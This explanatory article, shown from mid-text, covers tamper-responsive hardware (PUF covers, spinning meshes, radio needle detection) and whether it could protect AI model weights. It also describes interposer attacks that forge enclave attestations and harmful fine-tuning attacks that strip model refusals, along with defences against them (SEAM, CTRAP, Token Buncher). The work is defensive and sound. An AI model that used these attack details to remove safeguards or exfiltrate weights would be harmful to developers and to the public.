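At every later start, the device measures the cover again, gets a slightly different response X′, and calculates W ⊕ X′. X and X′ cancel wherever they match, so the result is the original codeword with errors only where they differ. The code can correct a limited number of these errors. The device then tries to decrypt its other keys with the recovered secret, and treats a failure as tampering.

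In a three-bit example, the secret is 1, the codeword is 111 and the response is 010, so the helper data is 101. If one bit of the response later drifts and the device measures 011, the calculation gives 110. Most of those bits are ones, so the device recovers the secret, 1. If damage instead flips all three bits of the original response, making it 101, the calculation gives 000 and the secret is lost.

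An ordinary error-correcting code corrects errors caused by drilling as readily as errors caused by temperature changes, even though the two effects can be told apart. Garb and colleagues found that a hole 300 micrometres wide destroys at least two electrodes and removes about 80 of the cover's estimated 560 bits of randomness. After the standard corrections, drilling widened the spread of the 128 values almost four times as much as temperature changes between 0 °C and 60 °C did.

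The researchers solved this with an idea from wiretapping theory, in which a sender chooses a code that the intended receiver can read but an eavesdropper with a noisier line can't. Here the drilled cover is the noisier line. They put the secret in the positions of the encoded message that survive temperature changes but not drilling. Other positions survive both, so they filled those with random data. Positions that survive neither hold fixed values.

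In simulations based on measured covers, 102 of the 128 positions were reliable in normal use, and only 22 of those were also readable after drilling. An attacker with a drilled cover would still have to search about 2^100 possibilities, which is infeasible. The device failed to recover its own secret in one to four of every million attempts.

These figures depend on how many failures the designer will accept. If the designer allows each position to be wrong 5% of the time, the attacker's search grows to about 2^163, but the owner will often lose access as well. The code works only between 5 °C and 35 °C, which suits a server room. A device that is switched off in a cold aircraft can't set off its alarm, and it should recover its key after warming up, provided the journey has not permanently changed the cover.

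The researchers designed the cover to detect holes of 250 to 300 micrometres. Lasers can drill holes less than 100 micrometres wide, but the attacker then has to pass a probe through the hole. The finest commercial needles have thin tips only 3.3 to 5 millimetres long, with a much thicker shaft behind, so a thick casing beneath the cover keeps them from reaching the circuit. While the device is running, its recovered key is in memory like any other key, so the device has to keep measuring the cover and erase the key if the measurements change.

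### A mesh that spins

Götte and Scheuermann's inertial HSM makes a coarse, cheap mesh hard to attack by spinning it. The computer inside stands still, and the mesh turns around it with a small sensor that measures the outward acceleration. At a speed of ω radians per second and a distance r from the axis, this acceleration is

a = ω²r

At 1,000 revolutions per minute, the acceleration 10 centimetres from the axis is about 110 times gravity. People tolerate about 20 times gravity for a few seconds, so an attacker can't rotate along with the mesh while working on it with a soldering iron, which the researchers call the "swivel chair attack". Halving the mesh's speed cuts the acceleration to a quarter, and that change is easy to detect.

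An attacker could instead try using a robot that rotates with the mesh. The robot would have to match the mesh's speed to about 50 parts per million to stay within a 5-millimetre window for ten seconds, and it would have to do delicate electrical work while spinning. The researchers judge this infeasible, though nobody has tried it on their device.

The mesh only has to sweep over every point once per turn, so it can have gaps that let in cooling air. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that a conventional sealed HSM could remove about 30 watts of heat from a processor, compared with 600 watts with an ordinary cooler. False alarms from vibration also look unlikely, since even the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake accelerated the ground at only about 0.3 times gravity.

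Their prototype had room for a Raspberry Pi. A toy quadcopter motor spun the mesh, solar cells lit by a lamp powered the mesh's electronics, and an infrared link carried the data. The mesh exceeded 1,000 revolutions per minute, although the researchers had to clamp the prototype to a workbench because it vibrated. After they corrected the sensor's fixed errors, the acceleration readings closely matched the formula.

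These tests covered the motion sensor and the links but did not include an attempt to break in. The weakest place is the shaft, where the mesh moves slowly and a tool might slip through. A second rotating disc inside could narrow the opening, but the prototype did not have one. The motor also needs much more power than a stationary mesh. At an estimated 10 watts, a large laptop battery would last ten hours, and a two-day courier journey would need five to ten such batteries.

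### Detecting a needle by radio

Meshes and covers work best around something small. Staat and colleagues wanted to protect a whole server, so they put two antennas inside its metal case. A signal from one reaches the other by many paths, bouncing off the walls and components, and anything that enters the case alters some of those paths. The system measures the received signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz and compares each with a reference. If the amplitude is a now and was b in the reference, the difference is

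d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

This is zero if nothing has changed and 0.2 if the amplitude has doubled. Averaging it over all frequencies gives one number to compare with the alarm threshold.

A robot lowered metal needles through pre-drilled holes. In an empty metal box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres deep. The radio field is weak close to the walls, so the first 10 millimetres or so of an insertion were hardly detectable.

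A running server was harder to monitor because its fans turn and its parts expand as they warm up. The researchers tested one for ten days with a changing workload, using needles 1 millimetre thick inserted 40 millimetres deep. They discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most in normal use and set the threshold so that no normal measurement caused an alarm. The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions with a laboratory instrument, and at 90 to 108 with radio chips that cost less than $5 each. All 117 positions were in the part of the server that the antennas covered well, and protecting the rest would take more antennas.

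In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) looked at two remaining problems: interference from fans, and attackers who transmit their own signals. They also wanted to use a much narrower band, because regulators restrict who may transmit across a band 7 gigahertz wide. Inside a desktop computer they mounted a panel of 64 small reflectors, each of which can switch between two states to change the signal's paths. They then tested a band only 20 megahertz wide by inserting a needle 0.3 millimetres thick to a depth of 20 millimetres at 250 positions.

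| Reflectors | Threshold set with fan | Tested with fan | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | Off | On | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | On | 0% | 77% |
| Adjusted to suppress the fan's effect | Off | On | 2% | 20% |
| Adjusted to suppress the fan's effect | On | On | 0% | 23% |

With random reflector settings, switching on one fan made the system almost useless at either threshold. Adjusting the reflectors removed most of the fan's effect, but the system still missed about one needle in five. It missed none in a separate test across the full 7 gigahertz.

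The panel also helps against an attacker who builds a copy of the computer, measures how a needle changes the signal, and transmits the opposite change to cancel it. In calculations based on measured data, the cancelling signal hid the needle well when the attacker knew the reflector settings. When the settings were secret and random, monitoring the best frequencies still detected more than 90% of the needles.

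Both studies used metal needles. Staat and colleagues suggest that a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire might disturb the radio waves less, but nobody has reported testing one. Jamming the system triggers the erasure, so they argue that an attacker gains nothing from it. That is true for a thief, but a saboteur could use jamming to erase the server's keys without opening the case, if the signal is strong enough to get through the metal.

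### Which designs have reached products

Commercial devices still use meshes. Götte and Scheuermann wrote in 2022 that HSM construction had changed little in two decades, and jaseg's *Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild* surveys about 30 devices that contain a mesh. Manufacturers can buy the monitoring circuit as a ready-made block for their own chips. Thales' *Mesh Sensor* measures resistance at up to 16 points and raises an alarm if a reading is too high or too low. It typically draws less than 4 microamps, so a 100 milliamp-hour battery could run it for almost three years.

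The PUF cover, the inertial HSM and the radio system were still research prototypes in the studies that describe them. Garb and colleagues presented their code as a step towards commercial use, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still listed PUF enclosures as something to explore for AI chips. Götte and Scheuermann say their inertial HSM is not ready for production. In both radio studies, the measuring equipment stood outside the case it was supposed to protect.

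The prototypes are also slower than the commercial mesh sensor.

| Design | Time for one measurement |
|---|---|
| Thales' mesh sensor | Under 100 microseconds |
| PUF cover | 50 milliseconds |
| Inertial HSM, as tested | 100 milliseconds |
| Anti-Tamper Radio, laboratory instrument | 250 milliseconds |
| Anti-Tamper Radio, cheap radio chips | 700 milliseconds |

All of these are probably fast enough against a careful attacker with a drill, who needs minutes or hours, but they are too slow against an explosive. The jet of Weingart's shaped charge would travel about 76 centimetres in 100 microseconds.

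The newest work that looks close to practical use improves the ordinary mesh. *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2026) describes a circuit that sends a sharp electrical pulse into the mesh and times the echoes, which form a fingerprint of that particular mesh. Damage adds an echo, as Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) explains, so the circuit could detect even a bypass that barely changes the total resistance. The parts cost less than €10, and the circuit detected every attack in the researchers' tests.

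It is hard to say how much better this is than the alternatives. Harrison and colleagues found few physical measurements of how small a disturbance a realistic attack can cause, and no comprehensive study of how much normal readings vary between devices and environments. Each group also chooses its own test attacks, so results for a 0.3-millimetre needle in a desktop computer and a 0.3-millimetre hole in a copper cover don't show which system a skilled attacker would find easier to defeat.

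## Can tamper-responsive hardware protect the weights of an AI model?

A hardware security module protects a few keys in a sealed package that gives off little heat. A server running a large AI model, by contrast, has hundreds of gigabytes to protect, runs hot and constantly exchanges data with neighbouring servers. Most of the computation runs on accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks.

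Weights are also harder to isolate than keys. Each IBM 4758 generated its own secrets, so breaking one card revealed nothing about the others. A company that serves a popular model loads the same weights into many servers, and a thief who defeats any one of them gets the whole model.

### Proposals for guarded accelerators

The most detailed proposals are mainly meant to verify how accelerators are used, rather than to protect weights. Governments may want proof of what a company or a rival country is doing with its accelerators, and the owner may then want to tamper with whatever provides that proof. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which grew out of a workshop in August 2024, suggests putting a device, a server or a whole rack in an enclosure with sensors that could trigger the deletion of keys and model weights.

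*Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). A small computer called the guarantee processor checks that the accelerator's work follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the processor and the accelerator from tampering. The same enclosure could protect the weights from theft.

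Petrie and Aarne would combine a mesh or radio sensing with detectors for radiation, lasers, voltage glitches, temperature and the rate of temperature change. IBM never solved the problem of telling a cold warehouse from an attacker's freezer spray. Measuring the rate of change could help, because a warehouse cools a device slowly. The device would still need a fixed lower temperature limit, because an attacker can cool it slowly too.

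They also suggest spreading the sensors around the enclosure and letting each one trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't disable the alarm at a single point. This makes false alarms more frequent. If each of ten sensors goes off by mistake once a century, the device erases itself about once a decade.

The sensors need a battery to keep running during shipping and power failures. The hardware-enabled mechanisms paper suggests a large battery outside the protected area and a smaller one inside. If someone removes the outer battery, the inner one keeps the sensors running long enough for routine maintenance and then triggers the tamper response.

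### Erasing secrets or disabling the chip

To keep the weights from an attacker, the device only has to erase information. Stopping an attacker who wants to use the accelerator without its restrictions is harder, because the device has to disable the chip.

| Response | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Erase keys and weights | The thief doesn't get the model | The accelerator may still run other models |
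| Erase the firmware, the chip's built-in software, or the key that unlocks it | The chip can't start | One leaked copy of the firmware could revive many chips |
| Activate antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently | The chip's circuits no longer work | The manufacturer has to design them into the chip |
| Discharge large capacitors into the chip | Excess voltage destroys its circuits | A false alarm destroys the chip |
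| Ignite nanothermite, a fine reactive powder, on the chip | Heat destroys its circuits | Still experimental, and a false alarm destroys the chip |

Petrie and Aarne consider the capacitors a good option for existing accelerators, because they don't require changes to the main chip. But destroying the processor doesn't necessarily erase the memory beside it, and that memory may contain the weights.

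### A 32-byte key and 80 gigabytes of memory

Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters of two bytes each, or 400 gigabytes in total. The owner encrypts the file and keeps the 32-byte key in battery-backed SRAM. Erasing the key makes all 400 gigabytes unreadable, and Skorobogatov's negative voltage pulse cleared SRAM in 5 microseconds.

While the model is running, its accelerators normally hold the weights in decrypted form in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM in the same package as the processor. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes of it, so eight H100s can hold the model with room to spare. Petrie and Aarne put the H100's memory bandwidth at about 3 terabytes a second. Overwriting the memory once would therefore take at least

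80 GB ÷ 3,000 GB/s ≈ 0.027 seconds

The eight accelerators can do this simultaneously, so the whole server also needs about 27 milliseconds. Nvidia's newer B200 has more memory (180 gigabytes) but also more bandwidth (8 terabytes a second), so it would take about 23 milliseconds. These best-case times assume that the overwriting starts immediately and runs at full speed.

Cutting the power would probably erase the weights more slowly than overwriting them. Even the fastest-fading DRAM that Halderman and colleagues tested took about 2.5 seconds to lose all its data without cooling, over 90 times as long as the H100 would need to overwrite its memory. Chilled modules kept their data far longer. The memory they tested came from ordinary computers that are now almost two decades old, so the results are only a rough guide to HBM. A designer would have to measure how long the HBM stacks keep data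 when hot and when chilled.

Overwriting also works on chilled memory, but it needs power and a working memory controller. A B200 draws up to 1,200 watts, so 23 milliseconds at full power takes about 27 joules, which capacitors inside the enclosure could supply. Overwriting is fast enough against someone with a drill but far too slow against an explosive, because the jet of a shaped charge could travel about 200 metres in 27 milliseconds.

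A sensible design would overwrite the memory first and then cut the power, and it would cut the power automatically if the overwriting failed. If the device also burns out the processor, it should do that last, because a ruined processor can't overwrite anything.

After a power cut, the thief would have to detach the HBM stacks from the package or restart the accelerator with their own software while the data lasts. They can't simply move the memory to another computer, as in an ordinary cold boot attack. Erasing the key that the accelerator needs to start would block the restart, which is the easier route.

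Partial erasure may protect weights less well than it protects keys. A 128-bit key can be unrecoverable if a fifth of its bits are wrong, but a neural network often still works after small changes to its weights. If 1% of the bits were wrong at random, about 85% of 16-bit weights would still be correct. A thief could set implausibly large values to zero and might repair much of the remaining damage with some further training. A designer should therefore require almost complete erasure.

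Another option is to encrypt the HBM and keep the key inside the processor. The device could then make the whole memory unreadable by erasing the 32-byte key. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating data with AES takes about 75 operations per byte. At 3 terabytes a second, this would use about 11% of an H100's computing power, though dedicated circuits might reduce this overhead. The processor's caches and registers would still hold some decrypted weights, but far less than 80 gigabytes.

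### Getting heat and data through the wall

Götte and Scheuermann estimated that a conventional sealed HSM could remove about 30 watts of heat. One B200 produces up to 40 times as much, and a rack of 72 would produce about 86 kilowatts.

The enclosure's wall can run between the chip and its cooling plate, but then it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the wall is further out, air or liquid has to carry the heat to it or through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, and using radio sensing to detect any change in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside through a heat exchanger in the wall, so that no coolant enters or leaves the enclosure.

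Data also has to cross the enclosure. The IBM 4758 needed only a thin, flexible cable, which ran between the folds of its mesh. An H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with nearby accelerators over Nvidia's NVLink connections, and another 128 gigabytes a second with the rest of the system. If these links leave the enclosure unencrypted, a thief can copy the weights from the cables without triggering a sensor. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption would use about 3% of the H100's computing power for NVLink and 0.5% for the link to the rest of the system. Encryption need not add much delay, because the accelerator can do most of the calculation before the data arrives.

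A larger enclosure leaves fewer fast links to encrypt. Accelerators inside a sealed rack, for example, could exchange data unencrypted. But the enclosure would give an attacker more surface to probe, and one successful break-in would expose every accelerator inside.

Encryption could also stop a dishonest administrator from copying the weights. In the flexHEG design, each guarantee processor generates a session key and sends it, encrypted, only to approved devices. Data that leaves an enclosure is then readable only inside another approved enclosure. Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients so that it can efficiently send the same data to many accelerators. An attacker who defeats one recipient's tamper response and extracts its keys can therefore also read the data that its senders transmit to other recipients.

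### Repairs and false alarms

Opening an enclosure for repairs gives an attacker an opportunity, so Petrie and Aarne would prefer to keep it closed permanently. This gets harder as the enclosure holds more accelerators. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be 34% in an enclosure of eight and 98% in an enclosure of 72. The owner could include spare accelerators and leave the broken ones inside. That works best when all the accelerators connect through central switches. In a grid like that of Google's TPU accelerators, a failed chip also disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

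False alarms are a bigger problem for a cluster than for a single HSM. Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators in separate enclosures, and each enclosure averages one false alarm a century. The company would have 1,000 false alarms a year, or almost three a day. If each alarm only erased keys and memory, the company could reload the weights from a backup, though a training run might have to restart from its last saved state. If each alarm destroyed an accelerator worth $30,000, the company would lose $30 million a year.

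Over three years, such a system would destroy about 3% of the accelerators. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that developers would accept an added cost of 1% to 2% in typical circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with strong support from leadership. Losses at that rate could use up the typical 1% to 2% budget before the company bought any sensors.

Erasing only the keys is cheaper, but an erased device can no longer prove that nobody has modified it, which is why IBM never returned erased 4758 cards to use. An owner would be more reluctant to retire an expensive accelerator, so an attacker could stage a false alarm and then return a modified accelerator to service.

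### What happened to servers without an enclosure

Cloud companies already offer hardware protection for data in use, called confidential computing. It relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), parts of a processor that keep a program's data encrypted in memory and hidden from the rest of the system. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that it ran the code the customer wanted.

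A developer could use attestation to run a private model on somebody else's server. The developer sends the encrypted weights, checks the server's attestation, and releases the decryption key only if the attestation is valid. This only works if the key that signs attestations stays secret.

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on these systems. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and its memory.

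| Attack | Memory type | Protections affected | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia Confidential Computing | Under $1,000 |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, which uses an interposer that behaves normally at first and then redirects protected memory addresses to places the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker can then corrupt encrypted data or replay old data.

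WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the memory traffic. They exploit deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data into the same ciphertext under the same key. An attacker who learns which ciphertexts correspond to which values can build a dictionary to decode secrets. Intel's early TEEs used stronger encryption that avoided this weakness, but they protected only a few hundred megabytes of memory. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) reports that this encryption is too slow for the terabytes of memory in a large server.

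Researchers used WireTap to obtain a key for signing SGX attestations in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe extending the attack to newer servers. They extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine and could use it to forge attestations for SGX and TDX. They also recovered signing keys used by OpenSSL, an encryption library, from a protected virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 processor. Earlier researchers had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

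The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which the server's owner already has. TEE.fail takes three minutes according to Goodin and about 15 according to the forum post, but either would fit into a maintenance visit.

The Nvidia result matters most for AI. Chuang and colleagues passed off a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, without needing to break into an accelerator's memory. They then ran the front end of a language model with no TEE protection while passing the checks. The same method could trick a developer into sending the key for its weights to an unprotected machine.

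The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls reduce the risk.

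Customers may have expected protection against physical attacks, even though the chipmakers exclude them. Goodin found that Nvidia had advertised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that Anthropic had said that enclaves included protections against physical attacks. Meta had made a similar claim, and Microsoft never mentioned the exclusion in its marketing. Goodin counted more than a dozen other organisations whose assurances he judged confusing, misleading or false.

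All three attacks require access to the memory connections, and an ordinary server does nothing when someone opens it and adds a circuit board. A tamper-responsive enclosure would address this step. In the IBM 4758, the processor, DRAM and keys are all behind the mesh, so an attacker would first have to get through the mesh without triggering an erasure. To stop TEE.fail, the enclosure would have to contain the server's main processor and its memory as well as the accelerator, because the attack targeted that memory.

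Without an enclosure, customers depend on guards and locked doors. The forum post argues that the large cloud companies' data centres have substantial physical security, but a customer often can't tell where a server is. Intel has specified a way for operators to sign a statement that they control a particular processor, though the tools for it had not shipped when the post appeared. Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends witnesses to check in person. Both can help a developer avoid a server in an attacker's basement, but neither would erase a key if an employee of a reputable data centre installed an interposer.

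Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. They expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

### What exists and what is only proposed

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Accelerators with confidential computing, including Nvidia's H100 and B200, are also on sale. The tamper-responsive enclosure for accelerators was still a proposal in both 2025 documents. According to the hardware-enabled mechanisms paper, researchers had not extensively tested existing anti-tamper methods on high-performance AI chips.

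Petrie and Aarne propose a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. It starts with a tamper-evident enclosure that would not erase anything. They estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years and data centres could have the result within one to three years. They gave tamper resistance a lower priority because they expected companies to develop it commercially to protect model weights.

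Building the protections into the accelerators would take longer. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for manufacturers to change their designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, the changeover would finish between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. Enclosures added to existing servers could arrive sooner, but they might be easier for an attacker to separate from the accelerator.

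Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. A high cost per device could be enough for the monitoring they had in mind, because a country trying to evade an agreement would have to defeat many enclosures. But a thief who wants a model's weights can spend the whole budget on a single enclosure.

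## Can an open-weight model be trained to destroy a capability when tampered with?

An open-weight model has no mesh, battery or erasure circuit, so the tampering itself has to cause any response. Before release, a developer can try to choose the model's parameters so that the changes an attacker needs for a harmful purpose also destroy something the attacker wants to keep.

To fine-tune a model, an attacker gives a training program example questions with the desired answers. The program calculates the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts those answers, and the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the opposite direction and repeats the whole process hundreds or thousands of times. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. The attacker chooses the examples, the learning rate and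 the number of steps, but the gradient also depends on the starting parameters, which the developer chooses.

### The first self-destructing models

The idea comes from Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted a model that would give an attacker no head start on a chosen harmful task but would still be useful for other work. Their measure of the head start was

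advantage = best score from the released model − best score from a random model

where the random model has the same design but untrained parameters, and the attacker fine-tunes both with the same examples and the same amount of experimenting. The developer wants an advantage of zero or less.

Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) simulates the attack during training. In an inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for a few steps. In an outer loop, the developer's program measures how well the attack worked and adjusts the original parameters to make it less effective, while keeping the loss on a desired task low. After many rounds, such attacks should make little progress when they start from the adjusted parameters.

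Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. They wanted the model to identify each person's profession but to resist learning to identify gender. They first replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a randomly initialized model could learn to identify gender from ten examples. The simulated attacker then tried 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings, in a search repeated six times. The MLAC model learned to identify gender about as poorly as a randomly initialized model did. An older method, which removed the information without rehearsing an attack, made no noticeable difference after fine-tuning. Rehearsing 16 fine-tuning steps was enough for MLAC to achieve this result, even though the attacker could take up to 1,000.

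Henderson and colleagues tested only one narrow task on a tiny model, and left larger models and stronger attackers to future work. They warned that developers might trust the mechanism too much, and pointed out that a developer must know the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it.

Despite the name, an MLAC model is supposed to keep working while learning one task badly, rather than destroy itself. Later researchers adapted the rehearsal to large language models in a method called TAR, which is designed to make a model's refusals survive fine-tuning. SEAM and CTRAP are methods designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the whole model.

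### A step that lowers one loss and raises another

A model with only two parameters, a and b, is enough to show how this could work. Suppose its loss on harmful answers is H and its loss on general tasks is G:

H = (a − 1)²

G = (a − b + 0.5)²

The developer releases the model with a = 0 and b = 0. The harmful gradient there is (−2, 0), so an attacker with a learning rate of 0.1 raises a to 0.2 in the first step and to 0.36 in the second.

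| | Harmful loss | General loss |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| After one step | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| After two steps | 0.41 | 0.74 |

The model gets better at harmful answers and worse at everything else. If G had depended only on b, the same two steps would have left it unchanged.

For small steps, the general loss changes by about

−(learning rate) × (h · g)

where h is the harmful gradient, g is the general gradient, and the dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results. Here g is (1, −1), so h · g is −2 and the formula predicts a rise of 0.2. The actual rise is 0.24. A developer who wants harmful training to do damage should therefore make h and g point in opposite directions.

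In this example, an attacker can still train in the harmful capability without losing general ability, because both losses are zero at a = 1 and b = 1.5. An attacker who trains on harmful and ordinary examples together follows the sum of the two gradients, and the first step leads to a = 0.1 and b = 0.1. The harmful loss falls to 0.81 and the general loss stays at 0.25. A real defence has to make such a route hard to find among billions of parameters.

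### How SEAM ties the gradients together

SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, introduced, trains a model to have opposing gradients. It minimises the sum of three terms:

L = L_unlearn + α L_refuse + β L_trap

- **L_trap** is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, (h · g) / (|h| |g|). It is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the two-parameter example it is about −0.71.
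- **L_unlearn** is −log(harmful loss). Minimising it raises the harmful loss, so an attacker needs more steps, each of which does more damage. The logarithm keeps this term from overwhelming the others as the harmful loss grows.
- **L_refuse** is the ordinary loss on polite refusals of harmful questions. It keeps the model stable, and without it the general scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

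Minimising the trap term takes a lot of computation because it requires second derivatives, which measure how each gradient would change if the parameters changed. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the full table of second derivatives would have about 5 × 10^19 entries.

SEAM avoids this by moving the parameters slightly and calculating the gradients again. In the two-parameter example, the first component of h is −2 at a = 0 and −1.998 at a = 0.001. Dividing the difference by 0.001 gives 2, the exact second derivative. For the whole model, the estimate is

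gradient of L_trap ≈ (1/ε) × { [h(θ + ε(u_g − c u_h)) − h(θ)] / |h| + [g(θ + ε(u_h − c u_g)) − g(θ)] / |g| }

where θ stands for all the parameters, u_h and u_g are the two gradients scaled to length 1, c is their cosine similarity, and ε is the size of the move. The program therefore needs four gradients and no table. Wang and colleagues proved that the error shrinks with ε, but a very small ε causes rounding errors, so they used 0.001. Even with this shortcut, the trap term made training take about three times as long.

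### What happened when the researchers attacked SEAM

Wang and colleagues trained their main model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, for 500 steps. They used 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a public dataset covering 14 categories of harm, and 4,000 ordinary examples from the Alpaca dataset. They set α to 1 and β to 0.01. Then they attacked the model with 1,000 other harmful examples at five learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest.

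In these results, harmfulness is a classifier's average score for the answers to harmful questions. The general score is the average on four standard tests, where guessing scores roughly 25%. The figures after the attacks are averages of 20 runs.

| Learning rate of attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: general score | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
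| Lowest | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 2.5 times lowest | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 4 times lowest | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 5 times lowest | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 10 times lowest | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The SEAM model still refused harmful requests after the gentler attacks, but after the stronger ones it output only strings of "to", "the" and commas. When the researchers removed the trap term, attacks hardly affected the general scores, so the collapse comes from the opposing gradients.

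They also tried the workaround from the two-parameter example, adding ordinary examples to the attack. The general score stayed at about 43 to 45, and harmfulness rose only to 9.4. Much longer attacks with small steps eventually destroyed the model. Attempts to repair a destroyed model also failed, with 50 passes through 10,000 examples raising its general score from 24.5 to 25.8 at best. However, an attacker could instead restart from a saved copy of the original file.

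Wang and colleagues counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeded 10 while its general score was still above 30. None of their main attacks on Llama 2 met both conditions, but three other results did. Two were on newer Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The third was on Llama 2, when the harmful examples came from categories that SEAM's training had not covered. SEAM still helped in all three cases. The highest harmfulness among them was 17.5, compared with 77.4 for the undefended model.

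### CTRAP rehearses one step

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced CTRAP, short for "collapse trap", in *CTRAP*. They had tested two methods that try to remove harmful knowledge. After about 400 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the protected models learned harmful answers about as well as an undefended one. The researchers attributed this to the models' general ability to learn, so they decided to target that ability.

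At each step of training, CTRAP does the following:

1. It calculates the harmful gradient h from a set of harmful examples.
2. It simulates one step of an attack, giving new parameters θ′ = θ − s h, where s is the step size.
3. It gives the simulated model ordinary dialogue and measures how far it is from answering with the single word "error" at every position.
4. It adjusts the real parameters θ to bring the simulated model closer to that useless output, while training the real model to behave normally.

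In symbols, it minimises

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ L_collapse(θ − s h)

where L_align is the loss on safe and helpful answers, λ sets the strength of the trap, and L_collapse is the average of −log(probability of "error"). If the simulated model gives "error" a probability of 1%, this loss is about 4.6, and at 90% it is about 0.1. SEAM only requires that the general loss rise during an attack, whereas CTRAP specifies what the ruined model should output.

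Yi and colleagues set both s and λ to 0.1. They trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and attacked them with 100 to 500 harmful examples. The harmful score is the percentage of exchanges that a moderation model judged harmful. On Gemma 2, the largest model, an attack with 300 examples produced a score of 43.8 without CTRAP and 2.5 with it. With 500 examples, the score was 65.5 without CTRAP and 11.3 with it. CTRAP also lowered the average score on Llama 2 from 34.2 to 10.4 and on Qwen 2 from 22.4 to 1.5. The extra training took 2.8 times as long as ordinary safety training, but a developer only has to do it once.

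CTRAP simulates a single step of an attack, while a real attack takes hundreds, so it relies on that step pointing in the same direction as the real attack. The step's size also matters. In one test, the harmful score was 2.2 with the chosen size, 12.2 with a step a tenth as large, and 10.5 with one ten times as large.

Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP to resist a more limited attacker than someone who downloads an open-weight model. It is meant for companies that fine-tune their own models on customers' data, where the attacker supplies examples but the company runs the training. Someone with the weights can also choose the learning rate, the number of steps and the training method.

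### Token Buncher and reinforcement learning

SEAM and CTRAP are both designed for an attacker who has a collection of harmful answers. An attacker who uses reinforcement learning needs only questions and a program that scores answers. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Token Buncher* that this method made models more harmful than ordinary fine-tuning did and damaged their general abilities less.

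Reinforcement learning depends on variety. If a model writes four identical refusals, all four receive the same score and training has nothing to prefer. Token Buncher therefore reduces the entropy of the model's answers to harmful questions. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next word or word fragment:

entropy = −Σ p log p

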